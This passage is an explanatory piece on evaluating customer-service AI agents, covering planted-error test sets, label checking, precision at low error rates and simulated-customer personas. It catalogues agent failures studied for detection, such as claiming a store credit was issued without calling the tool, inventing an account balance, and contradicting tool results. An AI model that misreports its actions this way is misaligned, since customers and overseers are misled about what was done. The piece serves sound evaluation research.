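| Optional arguments | Leaves out, adds or misstates an optional detail | Restricts the credit to kettles, which nobody asked for |
| Non-invocation confirmation | Claims an action without calling the tool | Says the credit is in her account but never issues it |
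| Non-invocation hesitation | Has everything it needs but doesn't call the tool | Asks if she would like to see some toasters after she accepts the credit |
| Non-invocation hallucination | Makes up information instead of looking it up | Says her balance is £50 without checking |
| Observation reasoning | Contradicts what the tool returned | Says the credit failed when the tool has confirmed it |

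Hamad and colleagues wrote five to seven examples for each category by hand. In one, a customer wants a bus from Vancouver to Seattle. In the original dialogue, the agent asks for the date and then searches. To create a premature invocation, the researchers moved the search one turn earlier, when the customer had named only the cities. Each example also lists the editing steps and explains how a reader could spot the error.

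They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a new clean conversation and the examples for one category, and asked it to plant an error of the same kind. Claude returned the rewritten turn, its position, the editing steps and an explanation. The team generated 300 conversations per category, or 2,400 in all.

In early trials, Claude tended to put errors near the start of a conversation or in the tool calls that appeared most often in the examples. A checker could have scored well just by flagging those places. The researchers therefore had a program pick a suitable turn at random and pass it to Claude as a hint, sometimes with the detail to get wrong.

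Edited mistakes can still be unrealistic. In the bus example, the premature search uses 12 March, a date the customer doesn't give until her next message. An agent that really searched too soon would have to guess the date, and would usually be wrong.

### What happens after the mistake

Deleting the tool call breaks the end of the kettle conversation. The balance lookup still returns £31 even though nobody has issued any credit, which could never happen in the shop's real software. The tester has to change the result to £0 and then decide what the agent says next. If the agent still says £31, the conversation has a second error. If it says £0, it reveals the first error and makes the checker's job easy.

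The simplest solution is to end the conversation at the mistake. Hamad and colleagues kept every turn up to the planted error and discarded the rest. This suits ToolCritic, which checks each reply before the customer sees it and sends the agent feedback if something looks wrong. It works less well for a reviewer of finished conversations, because much of the evidence comes after the mistake, for example when a customer writes back to say that her credit hasn't arrived.

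Another solution is to have someone notice the mistake and correct it, so that the original conversation can resume. Steindl and colleagues did this in nearly 1,900 MultiWOZ conversations for CoPrUS, although in their version the customer makes the mistake and the agent repairs it. They used two requests to Llama 3.1 70B. The first gave the model up to five earlier turns and asked for a message in which the customer was confused or strayed from the point. The second gave it that message and the customer's next original message, and asked for an agent reply to fit between them.

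These conversations could at most serve as controls when testing a checker, to see whether it blames the agent for a customer's confusion. But the method of inserting a mistake and a repair would work for agent errors too. In the kettle conversation, the customer could reply that she sees no credit, and the agent could apologise and issue it. The balance of £31 would then be correct, and the ending could stay as it was. The checker would still have to flag the agent's earlier false claim.

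A tester can also let the mistake spread and record which later mistakes follow from it. Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026), in *TRACE*, created 75 records of conversations with an assistant for finance staff, including its reasoning and tool calls. Fifteen are controls, and the other 60 each have a known cause. The planted fault is in the material that the assistant relies on, so the assistant's own replies can be reasonable given what it has read. The six fault categories are:

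- an outdated procedure (12 conversations)
- an outdated fact in the knowledge base (12)
- a fact missing from the knowledge base (11)
- a search that fails to find the right document, for example because it doesn't treat "guard" and "security" as related (10)
- a wrong description of a tool (9)
- a missing instruction in the assistant's standing orders (6)

In one conversation, an employee asks the assistant to check a consultant's $45,000 invoice. Company policy now requires the procurement office to approve anything over $25,000, but the assistant's procedure file still lists the threshold as $50,000. The assistant reads the file and clears the invoice. It ignores a database field showing that this supplier needs a procurement review and another showing that approval is pending, because the file has no instruction to check them. The employee later returns, angry, with an audit finding.

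Zhao and colleagues labelled the outdated file as the cause and the ignored fields as its effects. A checker that flagged only the ignored fields would detect a real problem, but a developer who acted on the flag would leave the outdated file in place. Their program identified the right step in 72.7% of cases, although no whole number out of 60 gives that percentage. In a separate comparison on ten of the longer conversations, it identified the right step in 40%.

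### Adding control conversations

The original kettle conversation is the best control for the altered one. The two differ only in a tool call, so a checker that flags both must be flagging something other than that difference.

The control should also stop where the altered conversation stops. If conversations with errors broke off early while controls ran to a goodbye, a checker could tell them apart by their endings. Hamad and colleagues avoided this by training their detector on clean conversations cut off at random points, and testing it by showing it each conversation one turn at a time and asking about the latest turn.

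They did less to control for writing style. Their 2,400 controls came straight from SGD, while Claude had rewritten the turns with errors. Almost every turn Claude had written was wrong, so the detector could have learned to recognise Claude's phrasing instead of the errors. A tester can prevent this by having the same model reword some correct turns without changing their meaning, and including those among the controls.

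Some controls should be difficult. The kettle shop's agent might correctly refuse a refund while the customer is angry, or say that the credit tool is down and pass her to a human representative. A checker that had learned to look for unhappy customers or failed requests would wrongly flag both.

A small set of controls gives little information about a checker's false-alarm rate. The checker in TRACE flagged none of the 15 controls, but a checker that wrongly flags 18% of sound conversations would also flag none of 15 about one time in twenty.

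### Checking the labels

A program can do part of this work. For the kettle conversation, it can confirm that the log contains no call to issue credit, that the turns before the mistake match the original, and that the balance is zero. Zhao and colleagues ran five checks of this kind, including whether each tool's output matched the source file word for word, whether the planted fault was in the file named in the label, and whether the label identified the first step at which the fault appeared. All 75 conversations passed. Checks like these catch clerical mistakes, but they can't show whether the error is believable or whether a conversation has a second, unplanned error.

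To check the labels, somebody has to read the conversations, preferably without seeing the labels. For each category, Hamad and colleagues read ten of the 300 conversations at random. If more than one of the ten didn't fit the category's definition, they improved the instructions to Claude and generated the set again. They concluded that at most 10% of the labels were wrong.

A sample of ten can't support that. If a share *q* of a category's labels are wrong, the chance that the category passes is

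$$(1-q)^{10} + 10q(1-q)^9$$

which gives these results:

| Labels that are wrong | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 74% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 40% | 5% |

A category with one wrong label in five would pass more than a third of the time, and repeated attempts make this worse. If new instructions didn't help and the true share of wrong labels stayed at 20%, the category would have a 76% chance of passing at least once in three tries.

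The eight samples are more informative together than individually. If each had one wrong label, the total would be 8 in 80, which would make an overall share above about 17% unlikely. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of a category's labels are wrong, the team would have had to read 29 conversations and find no wrong labels. For 5%, the number is 59, assuming readers never miss a wrong label. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, make the same calculation for a related task and put the number at about 75 if readers notice 80% of problems.

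The ToolCritic paper shows how easy it is to introduce a second error by accident. Its example of an optional-argument error is a bus search in which the agent adds a limit on transfers that the customer never asked for. The search also swaps the two cities, so the customer who wants to go from Vancouver to Seattle gets buses from Seattle to Vancouver. By the paper's own definitions, that is a required-argument error. A detector that reported it would be correct, even though the example is labeled only for the transfer limit.

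Wrong labels also limit the score a checker can get. If 10% of the conversations labelled as having an error had none, a perfect checker would appear to catch only 90% of the errors.

Checking the labels with another language model is cheaper but may not be reliable enough. Steindl and colleagues used the model Prometheus 2 to score each inserted message from 1 to 5. They generated up to ten versions of each message and kept the first to score at least 4, or the best of the ten if none did. People then rated 100 of the messages, half of which the model had accepted. Steindl and colleagues report that 18% were accepted by the model but rejected by people, and 33% were rejected by the model but accepted by people. If these are percentages of all 100 messages, as they seem to be, people disagreed with the model about half the time and rejected more than a third of the messages it had accepted.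 Steindl and colleagues call the agreement sufficient, but also say that some of the finished conversations don't make sense. That may be tolerable in training data, but in a test, each such conversation could lead to a false alarm or a missed error that isn't the fault of the checker being tested.

### From planted errors to natural ones

ToolCritic's detector is a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 225 of the 300 conversations in each category and an equal number of clean ones. (The paper gives the training share as 70%, but 225 out of 300 is 75%.) It caught about 90% of the planted errors that it hadn't seen in training, and about 80% of its flags were right. Its most common false alarm was hesitation, which is understandable because an agent that asks one more question may be wasting time or being careful.

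The detector was trained entirely on planted errors, but it was of some use on natural ones too. Hamad and colleagues then tested it on three agents, all since replaced by much better models. When the detector flagged a reply, the agent received its explanation and had one chance to revise. With Claude 3 Sonnet as the agent, this raised the share of conversations with all the right tool calls and no unnecessary actions from 14% to 28%. Naming only the type of error raised the share to just 20%.

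The paper gives no detection rate for natural errors, but a human review of Claude's revisions allows a rough estimate. The reviewers sorted turns by what the feedback had done:

| Result of the feedback | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Corrected an error | 26.7% |
| Improved a reply that was already correct | 26.7% |
| Made no difference | 28.9% |
| Introduced an error | 6.7% |
| Missed an error | 11.1% |

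The detector therefore led to a correction for about 71% of the errors and missed the rest, compared with 90% caught in the test on planted errors. This drop could be chance, because the percentages fit a total of 45 turns, only 17 of which had an error. The false alarms are more worrying, because only 30% of the flags led to the correction of an error. Even if every revision that made no difference had also concerned a real error, the figure would be 63%, still well below the 80% for planted errors. The detector may have partly learned to recognise Claude's style, or natural replies may be harder to judge.

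One way planted errors can mislead is by being too obvious. When Hamad and colleagues trained the detector on only 22 examples per category, it was good at finding false confirmations, made-up information and replies that contradicted a tool. It found about half of the wrong tools and hesitations, and did worst on premature calls and wrong arguments. The researchers suggest that for the easy categories it may have relied on shortcuts that may exist only in synthetic data.

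TRACE has a similar problem. Its checker correctly separated all 60 conversations with unhappy users from the 15 controls, but so did a model given little more than the question "Is the user dissatisfied?" Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that current models are good at recognising dissatisfaction, but it may equally be because the users in these conversations complain very plainly. The employee with the audit finding, for example, asks why the assistant didn't mention the new rule and says her performance review will suffer. Dissatisfaction would be much harder to detect in a customer who quietly gave up.

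Planted errors may also be too isolated. Each of ToolCritic's altered conversations has one intended mistake, and everything before it is correct. In the test on natural mistakes, the researchers also replaced the agent's earlier replies at every turn with the correct ones from the dataset, because the customer's lines were fixed and the conversation had to stay coherent. As a result, the detector was never given a conversation in which the agent misreads an order at the start and builds on that mistake from then on.

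ToolCritic has 300 conversations in every error category, but real errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly. Among Claude 3 Sonnet's replies, the detector flagged premature calls most often and argument errors next. Those were the hardest categories for it to learn, though with the full training set it did about equally well on most categories. Steindl and colleagues used 60% failures to understand, 20% misunderstandings and 20% stray questions, but they had no data on the real mix either.

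The mix matters because a checker's overall detection rate is a weighted average,

$$R = \sum_c w_c r_c$$

where $r_c$ is the share of errors it catches in category $c$, and $w_c$ is that category's share of all errors. Suppose a checker catches 95% of errors in five categories and 60% in the other three. With equal numbers planted in each, it scores 82%. If the three hard categories make up four fifths of the errors in live service, it will catch 67%. This is the easiest of the problems to fix, because a company that has read a few hundred of its own failures can estimate the weights and recalculate the average.

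Mohl and colleagues had reason to distrust planted errors and left them out of their final test. They built language-model checkers, called scanners, to find flaws in the tasks used to test agents, such as a broken tool or an answer left where the agent can find it. The agents' ordinary runs contained few clear flaws, so the team planted some. In one version, they put the correct answer in the agent's instructions, told the agent not to reveal it, and hid those instructions from the scanner.

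The planted flaws were often impossible to find because many agents ignored the answer and did the work themselves, sometimes incorrectly, leaving no sign of the flaw in the transcript. When the team told agents to announce that they knew the answer, or to look for it on the web, the scanners flagged nearly every case, but the team considered these cases "much less realistic". The team used the planted flaws to improve the scanners' instructions, but measured the scanners' performance only on runs that people had graded. The team doesn't explain this choice, but a test made up of invisible and obvious flaws would have been little help in measuring how well the scanners found flaws in between.

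Their final test also revealed a failure that the planted flaws hadn't. The runs used in development had no customers. In the customer-service conversations of τ²-bench, the GPT-5.4 scanner mistook routine mentions of order details for leaked answers. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 scanner with the same instructions didn't make this mistake.

A bad result on planted errors is more informative than a good one. If a checker has the log and still misses that an agent issued £13 instead of £31, the company shouldn't expect it to do better on subtler mistakes. Catching every such error shows only that the checker isn't one of the worst.

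### When errors are rare

Even if planted errors were perfect copies of natural ones, a test with equal numbers of faulty and sound conversations would give the wrong idea of how a checker performs in service. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, depends on how common errors are. If a share $p$ of conversations contain an error, and the checker catches a share $r$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then

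$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

Take a checker that catches 90% of errors and flags 5% of sound conversations, and give it 1,000 conversations.

| | Half contain an error | 2% contain an error |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with an error | 500 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 450 | 18 |
| False alarms | 25 | 49 |
| Precision | 95% | 27% |

The checker is equally good in both columns, but almost every flag in the first would mark a real error, while nearly three in four flags in the second would be false.

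Hamad and colleagues partly allowed for this by testing every turn, so error-free turns far outnumbered those with errors. But errors may be rarer still in service. If one test turn in 15 had an error, their results would imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 1.6% of error-free turns. With an error in one turn in 100, its precision (the share of flagged turns that contain errors) would fall from 80% to about 36%.

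Mohl and colleagues ran into this problem with their GPT-5.4 scanner for broken tools. It caught an estimated 74% of the flawed runs and wrongly flagged 11% of the sound ones. Only 16% of the runs it flagged had the flaw, which implies that about 3% of all runs did.

Raising the detection rate hardly improves precision, which would be only 29% even if the checker caught all 20 errors in the second column. A checker that caught 18 of the 20 would reach 80% precision only if it cut its false alarms from 5% of sound conversations to less than 0.5%. The tester would need about 650 control conversations with no false alarms to show a rate that low. A test set should therefore have far more controls than planted errors, but most have equal numbers or, like TRACE, fewer controls.

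A company could instead measure precision directly by running the checker on live conversations and reading the ones it flags. The second column has only 67 flagged conversations. Missed errors are much harder to count because they are among the other 933. Mohl and colleagues aimed to read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged runs from each set of tasks, and weighted each by the number of unread runs it represented. For broken tools, they found ten real flaws, and the GPT-5.4 scanner had flagged nine of them. But the one it missed represented many unread runs, so the estimated share of flaws caught was 74% rather than 90%, with a margin of error from 42% to 100%.

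The same would happen in the kettle shop. A reviewer who read 25 of the 933 unflagged conversations would have a 95% chance of finding neither of the two missed errors, and the checker would then seem to catch everything. If the reviewer did find one, the estimated number of missed errors would be about 37, and the estimated detection rate would drop to about 33%, when the true rate is 90%. Despite their faults, planted errors give a much steadier estimate of what a checker misses, so a company does best to use them for that and to measure false alarms on its live conversations.

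## Giving simulated customers a persona

Testers use planted errors to evaluate the checker, but to find the mistakes an agent makes by itself, they need simulated customers to talk to it. Customers who all behave alike will bring out the same few mistakes, so testers give each one a persona, which is a set of attributes such as patience, expertise, mood or age.

### Four things people call a persona

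For the customer with the 41-day-old kettle, a persona might cover any of the following:

- who she is (68, retired, using an old phone)
- how she writes (short messages, no punctuation)
- how she behaves when things go badly (asks for a manager at the first refusal)
- what she wants (her money back)

Published personas often mix different kinds of attributes. The simulated shopper in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) has six attributes. Of these, message length and typing errors concern writing, decisiveness concerns behaviour, and price sensitivity partly concerns what the shopper wants. The prompt in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) has separate fields for the goal, demographics and writing style, but none for behaviour under difficulty.

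The customer's goal is the most important thing to keep separate from the persona. Suppose a tester runs 100 conversations with a patient customer who wants store credit and 100 with an impatient one who wants a refund, and the agent makes errors in 5 of the first hundred and 20 of the second. Impatience may have caused the difference, but so may the request, since a refund on day 41 is harder to handle because the agent has to refuse it. Running more conversations won't separate the two causes, because every impatient customer also made the harder request. If both customers want a refund, the tester can attribute the difference to the persona. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives a patient customer and an impatient, sceptical one the same task, transferring $50 to a friend.

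A shared goal can also hide differences between personas. *SimPersona* (2026) describes a program that learned types of buyer from people's clicks in online shops. The program rated how much each buyer explores as low, medium or high, but simulated buyers at all three levels averaged about 1.3 searches or product views. Every buyer's goal named a product category, so even those rated low had to look for something. A tester who wants to compare explorers with non-explorers needs a goal that allows both behaviors.

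### One returns request from three customers

In the invented examples below, all three customers have the same instruction: ask for a refund on the 41-day-old kettle, but accept store credit if the agent keeps refusing.

| Persona | First message | After the agent refuses a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient, terse | "need to return a kettle. refund pls" | "ridiculous. get me a manager" |
| Anxious, apologetic | "Hi, sorry to bother you! I think I've left this a bit late, but could I possibly return my kettle? It came 41 days ago." | "Oh no, that's my fault, I should have checked. Sorry to have wasted your time." |
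| Vague, talkative | "So my sister was here at the weekend and we got talking about kettles, and now I don't know what to do about mine." | "But my sister sent hers back ages after she bought it and they were lovely about it." |

Only the anxious customer gives the date. The agent has to look it up for the other two, and it must first find out that the vague customer wants to return something. The refusals also test different things. The impatient customer pressures the agent to give in, while the anxious one is ready to leave before anyone has mentioned store credit. An agent that mentions store credit only when asked will fail her, and she won't complain.

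A persona can also change the facts of a case without the tester intending it. A model playing the talkative customer might well add that the kettle leaks. Most shops treat faulty goods differently, so store credit would no longer be the right answer, and the comparison would fail for the same reason as before. Testers should read some of the conversations to check that every customer still makes the same request.

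### Descriptions and lists of attributes

The simplest persona is a sentence of prose or a short list. *SDialog* (Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit in which the tester fixes some of a customer's attributes and a language model fills in the rest. In a demonstration with a call-centre agent, ten customers wanted to change a billing address and ten asked about service plans. The agent had to verify the account only for the address changes. The researchers set each customer's politeness to rude, neutral or high, and the model supplied a name, age, gender and degree of urgency.

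Each customer talked ten times to each of four versions of the agent, built on different sizes of the open model Qwen3. On the address changes, the version with 8 billion parameters made the right tool calls in the right order in 83% of conversations, but the 14-billion version did so in only 56%. Burdisso and colleagues compare the models but not the levels of politeness, so the demonstration doesn't show whether rude customers got worse service. A breakdown by politeness would have been hard to interpret, because ten customers make only three or four per level, and the rude ones might also have been younger or in more of a hurry. Testing the effect of politeness would require three copies of one customer that differ only in politeness.

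A persona description may also have little effect on how a simulated customer behaves. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) described each of eight customer types in two ways and tested both versions on five customer-service agents. The ordinary version of the "Anxious Inquirer" calls the customer hesitant, repetitive and apologetic, and adds a few sample phrases. The other version specifies how often she should use certain kinds of language: many hedges, questions and polite phrases, and no jargon.

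To see whether the personas differed, the researchers compared conversations by the short sequences of letters in the customer's messages. Their score is the chance that two conversations by the same persona are more alike than two by different personas. In text, the models that improved scored 45% to 57% with descriptions and 59% to 67% with stated rates. Three Gemini configurations and the related open model Gemma stayed between 40% and 48% either way.

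Konnelly and colleagues treat 50% as the score for personas that nobody could tell apart, but 40% may be nearer the mark. Each persona ran the same five errands once per agent, so two conversations by the same persona were always about different errands, while a fifth of the pairs from different personas shared one. If a shared errand always makes two conversations more alike, personas that changed nothing would score

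$$0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 0\% = 40\%$$

On that reading, the descriptions had a modest effect on several models, and three of the four configurations that didn't improve were close to having no persona.

The stated rates account for only part of the improvement. The version with rates also included a list of rules, some of which told the model to stop behaving like a helpful assistant. On GPT-5 mini, the score was 45% with the description, 52% with the rates alone and 65% with the rates and the rules, so about two thirds of the gain came from the rules. The output could still sound artificial, with politeness often reduced to a repeated "Thank you so much!" and hesitation to an "um" at the start of a sentence.

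A persona may change how a simulated customer talks without changing what she decides. In *AgentPersonaBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this by hiding one trait in a profile with hundreds of others and setting a task that never mentioned it. For example, a vegan persona asks for dinner ideas while a scripted assistant keeps suggesting fish. The best model acted in keeping with its persona in 84.7% of tasks. But when the same situation was presented as a questionnaire, a chat, a website and a desktop program, models stayed consistent with the trait in all four formats only 37.9% to 64.3% of the time.

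The best model there was Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the earlier Gemini 3.5 Flash was among those whose writing hardly varied in the test by Konnelly and colleagues. These are different models, so the results only hint that a model may be good at choosing like a persona and bad at writing like one. A tester has to check both, because an "impatient" customer who types angrily but patiently answers six questions about her order doesn't test how the agent handles impatience.

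### Personas made of numbers

Describing a simulated customer as "impatient" leaves the degree of impatience up to the model. In *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026), Khedar, Eshita and colleagues at the payments company PayPal instead describe each customer with 23 values.

| Tier | Values | How the program sets them |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 6: jurisdiction, age bracket, channel, device, language proficiency, time available | Draws each at random from fixed proportions |
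| Behaviour | 12, including patience, assertiveness, politeness and digital literacy | Takes a number from a named profile and adds a little noise |
| Emotion | 5: frustration, anxiety, trust, confidence, stress | Draws a number from the profile's range, then shifts it to suit the situation |

The values in the lower two tiers run from 0 to 1. For a behavioural trait, the program computes

$$t = t_{\text{profile}} + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ 0.08^2)$$

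and cuts off anything outside that range. The noise keeps customers with the same profile from being copies of each other.

The program turns the numbers into text for the language model. Values below 0.35 count as low and values of 0.70 or more count as high, so an invented customer with a patience of 0.33 and an assertiveness of 0.68 has low patience and medium assertiveness. The program adds a ready-made sentence for each trait, then applies seven rules about pairs of traits. One rule covers customers with a patience of at most 0.40 and an assertiveness of at least 0.60, so the program adds that this customer escalates quickly when blocked.

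Emotions work in a similar way but depend on the situation. If her frustration starts at 0.50, it counts as medium. A disputed charge adds 0.25, which makes it high, while a routine checkout leaves it unchanged. The program then picks one of four levels of clarity for her request, from "Dispute this charge" to "something's not right with my account", and joins all these pieces into one prompt.

The trait scores lose much of their precision when thresholds convert them into sentences. Customers with a patience of 0.36 and 0.69 get the same sentence, while those at 0.34 and 0.36 get different ones. Khedar and colleagues report that the noise pushed 14.7% of traits across a threshold. If the twelve traits crossed independently, about one customer in seven would match their profile on all of them.

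Emotions also stay fixed for the whole conversation, so an agent that asks for the order number three times won't make the customer any angrier. *Agentic Persona Control and Task State Tracking for Realistic User Simulation* (Karthikeyan, 2025) describes simulated restaurant customers whose mood can change. Before each message, one program works out how much of the order is complete, and another uses that progress and the customer's biography to choose a mood, such as casual or frustrated. The order is stored separately, so a change of mood shouldn't change what the customer orders.

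Khedar and colleagues used eight customer profiles to generate 64,698 conversations in three collections. In the largest collection, with 49,331 conversations, an LLM judge assessed whether the agent achieved the customer's goal. The success rate ranged from 51.2% for the "budget-conscious" profile to 67.0% for "tier 1", a knowledgeable and cooperative customer.

This shows that the agent's results are sensitive to the persona. Khedar and colleagues also write that the vector faithfully reproduces how hard real customers are to serve, but the spread can't show that. If the simulated budget-conscious customers had rejected every offer, the spread would have been wider and the customers less realistic. A similar gap between real budget-conscious customers and real cooperative ones would be evidence of realism, but the paper gives no such figures. Khedar and colleagues also acknowledge that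 people have not yet judged whether the simulated customers' messages are realistic.

Part of the spread may come from the scenarios rather than the persona. Khedar and colleagues mention that the "Curious" profile had harder scenarios in the bookings collection, and they don't say whether the other profiles all faced the same ones. Their test of the emotional tier has a similar weakness, because it changed the task along with the mood. The "power user" pushed back in 23% more turns during disputes than at checkout, which they attribute to the shift in emotions, but people also have more to push back about in a dispute.

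The results for clarity are more useful to a tester. Vague wording seems to hurt the agent more when the customer is error-prone, although Khedar and colleagues describe the effects of persona and clarity as simply adding up. Between the simplest wording and the vaguest, the agent's success rate fell by 17 points with tech-savvy customers and by 25 points, to 36.5%, with error-prone ones. Testing persona and clarity separately would have missed the worst combination.

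Simulated customers may exaggerate their personas in particular. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), a study of eight language models, found that the models that followed their personas most closely made the differences between traits far larger than they are among people. Human ratings don't rule this out. For *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), people with at least two years in service jobs rated 200 simulated complaint dialogues on a five-point scale. For adherence to the persona, 99.0% of the ratings were 4 or 5, compared with 85.6% for realism. Although the realism ratings were still good, the difference suggests that some customers fitted their descriptions well without being very believable, as caricatures would.

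### Personas from business records

Khedar and colleagues wrote their profiles by hand. Zhang, Ling and colleagues instead start from operating figures about the sellers that an agent will serve (*From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML). To protect the sellers' privacy, they use synthetic figures with the statistical properties of real ones. Each persona has seven adjustable personality dimensions.

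The paper also has ten deliberately difficult customer types. The researchers first listed five ways an agent might fail, then used greedy set cover to choose types that would together provoke all five. This method repeatedly picks the type that covers the most failures not yet covered. For the kettle shop, the list might include giving in to pressure and losing track of what the customer has already said. A customer who demands a refund three times would cover only the first, but one who also keeps changing her order number would cover both.

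Results differed widely between agent designs. A plain agent failed with 61% of the difficult personas, and one that reasoned step by step before answering failed with 50%. Agents that kept an explicit record of what they believed about the situation reached the goal 75% to 77% of the time, about 37 points more than the plain agent. This is a good reason to choose the record-keeping design, but it is weak evidence of how often any of these agents would fail in service, because the researchers built the customers to make agents fail. Like scripted tests, the method can also miss failures that nobody listed, because no simulated customer is designed to provoke them.

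The dimensions were hard to control. Zhang and colleagues paired each one with measurable features of the customer's behaviour. In 41% of the pairs, changing the dimension shifted the feature's average by more than 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect, but only 19% showed a strong linear relationship. Raising impatience from 0.2 to 0.4 might therefore do nothing, while raising it again to 0.6 might turn a mild customer into a furious one. A tester can't assume that a setting of 0.5 will produce a customer halfway between mild and furious.

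### NatWest's digital twins

Business figures describe customers as a group, but the team at NatWest models each simulated customer on a real customer's past case. The bank builds these "digital twins" from transcripts of telephone calls. The team uses them to test a chatbot for people who report a suspicious or unwanted payment. The chatbot asks questions, classifies the case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive, and sends the customer to the right team. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes the chatbot in more detail.

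Iglesias and colleagues describe a twin with the formula

$$r_t = g(q_t, s, h, p)$$

Here $r_t$ is the twin's reply at turn $t$, and $g$ is the language model that writes it. The model receives four things:

- $q_t$, the chatbot's latest message
- $s$, standing instructions on how to imitate a customer, with phrases from real ones
- $h$, the customer's history, including past conversations, case details and transactions
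- $p$, an optional change of personality, such as "angry" or "confused"

Separating $h$ from $p$ is the best feature of the design because it allows the comparison that the kettle shop's tester wanted. The bank can run the same customer with the same missing £200 as calm, then angry, then confused, and any consistent difference in the chatbot's results should come from the personality.

The team first used 600 transcripts to test whether the twins resembled the real customers, with two measures that usually run from 0 to 1. Cosine similarity compares the meaning of two texts after a program converts each into a list of numbers. BLEU measures how much their words and short phrases overlap. The best twins, built on GPT-4.1, averaged 0.852 for cosine similarity and 0.190 for BLEU, so they made much the same points as the customers in different words.

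The test was easier than a live conversation, though. At each turn, the researchers gave the twin the real chatbot's message from the transcript, regardless of what the twin had written. A strange answer therefore couldn't send the conversation off course, and the next question often contained hints about what the real customer had replied. In a validation run, the chatbot responds to the twin, so small departures can build up. The twin's history apparently also included the conversation it was imitating, which would make a resemblance likely.

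A cosine similarity of 0.852 is also hard to judge without a baseline. Most of these customers are reporting a payment they regret or don't recognise, so two unrelated customers might score quite highly too. Comparing each twin with a different customer would have shown how much of the 0.852 was due to imitation, but Iglesias and colleagues report no such comparison.

The team next tested whether the twins' mistakes led to wrong classifications in 750 other transcripts. An LLM judge attributed a wrong classification to the twin in 24 cases (3.2%). The twins had left out something important in 11, invented facts in 7 and got details wrong in 6. The team adds that wrong details nearly always came with one of the other problems, so the number of separate conversations may be closer to 18.

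The 3.2% figure counts only fidelity errors that spoiled a result. It excludes cases where a twin invented a phone notification without affecting the classification, so the share of conversations with some invention could be higher. Even 3.2% may matter. If the chatbot appeared to misclassify 10% of cases, the twins would have caused nearly a third of those errors, and a developer would waste time trying to fix them.

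The twins were also too calm. A language model rated messages from the twins and the real customers against statements from a personality questionnaire, on a scale from 1 to 5. The twins scored within half a point of the originals on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, but lower on neuroticism, the tendency to worry and get upset. People who have just lost money are often upset, and language models tend to be polite. When the researchers told the twins to be angry, their neuroticism scores rose.

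Angry twins also scored lower on agreeableness and conscientiousness, which had been about right, so the instruction probably fixes one trait but distorts two others. A narrower instruction, such as "you are frightened about your money", might work better. The ratings also call for some caution. Atreya and colleagues found that an LLM judge agreed with human experts on 79% to 92% of yes-or-no ratings for qualities such as factual accuracy, but on only about 60% for empathy and frustration. Guessing would often come close to 60%, and the neuroticism score depends heavily on detecting frustration.

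Iglesias and colleagues then varied the twins' mood and talkativeness. The chatbot's performance was stable with angry, anxious, frustrated and panicked customers. Only confused customers raised the number of inconclusive classifications, because they didn't provide enough information. The paper gives no figures for these tests, so "stable" could include small differences.

An inconclusive result isn't necessarily an error. If a customer can't say whether she made a payment herself, the chatbot is right not to guess. It is at fault only if a better question would have got the answer, so somebody has to read those conversations. The result also suggests focusing tests on confused customers more than angry ones. Anger changes how a customer says something, but confusion changes what the chatbot finds out, so it is less surprising that a chatbot that sorts cases has trouble with it.

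### Stereotypes in demographic personas

The NatWest team also gave twins different genders, ages, nationalities and levels of English, and reported consistent accuracy across the groups. This could mean that the chatbot works equally well for all the groups, or that the twins all wrote in much the same way, whatever age or nationality the prompt gave them.

In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent System for Simulating and Analyzing Marketing and Consumer Behavior* (2025), simulated elderly consumers were hard to tell from middle-aged ones and rarely mentioned their health or difficulty with technology. A simulated seven-year-old asked for coffee when tired. If simulated 75-year-olds write like 45-year-olds, a chatbot that confuses real 75-year-olds will still pass the test.

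Models can also make the opposite error and stereotype a group. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, had five open models describe themselves as members of 15 groups defined by gender and by race or ethnicity. The researchers looked for words that appeared significantly more often for a group than for white or male personas. These included "resilience" and "strength" for Black women, "salsa" for Hispanic men, and "faith" for Middle Eastern men and women. Descriptions by nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas tended to contain more of these words and to be less varied.

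Some models switched to another language, although all the prompts were in English. When the prompt told OLMo 2 32B to think of a person explicitly described as Hispanic, 98.8% of the self-descriptions were mostly in another language. In a service test, this could produce a false finding of discrimination. NatWest's chatbot, like many such systems, blocks messages that aren't in English. If a simulated Hispanic customer switched to Spanish, the chatbot would block the messages, and the tester might conclude that it fails Hispanic customers, most of whom would have written in English on an English website.

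These models are old now, and a request to describe oneself invites remarks about identity, unlike a request to return a kettle. Service conversations may therefore show less stereotyping. However, earlier models had the problem too. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) drew on studies with 3,200 people and 16 demographic identities, and found that four such models misrepresented groups and portrayed their members as too similar.

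Lutz and colleagues got fewer stereotyped words and more variety when they implied a persona's demographic group with a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia", than when they stated it. An interview format, in which the persona has already answered questions about its race and gender, also helped. Both methods almost eliminated the switch to other languages. But a name can also bring unintended associations. A model given the name "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", which the researchers had chosen as a Black American surname, wrote about a history enthusiast from Paris.

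Personas that stereotype less can still differ from each other in the wrong ways. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared personas with a real opinion survey, checking whether they reproduced which of two demographic groups favoured a position more. The personas got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51, with 10 ties. The survey covered opinions rather than service conversations, but a model that does no better than chance at this is a poor guide to which group will have trouble with a returns form.

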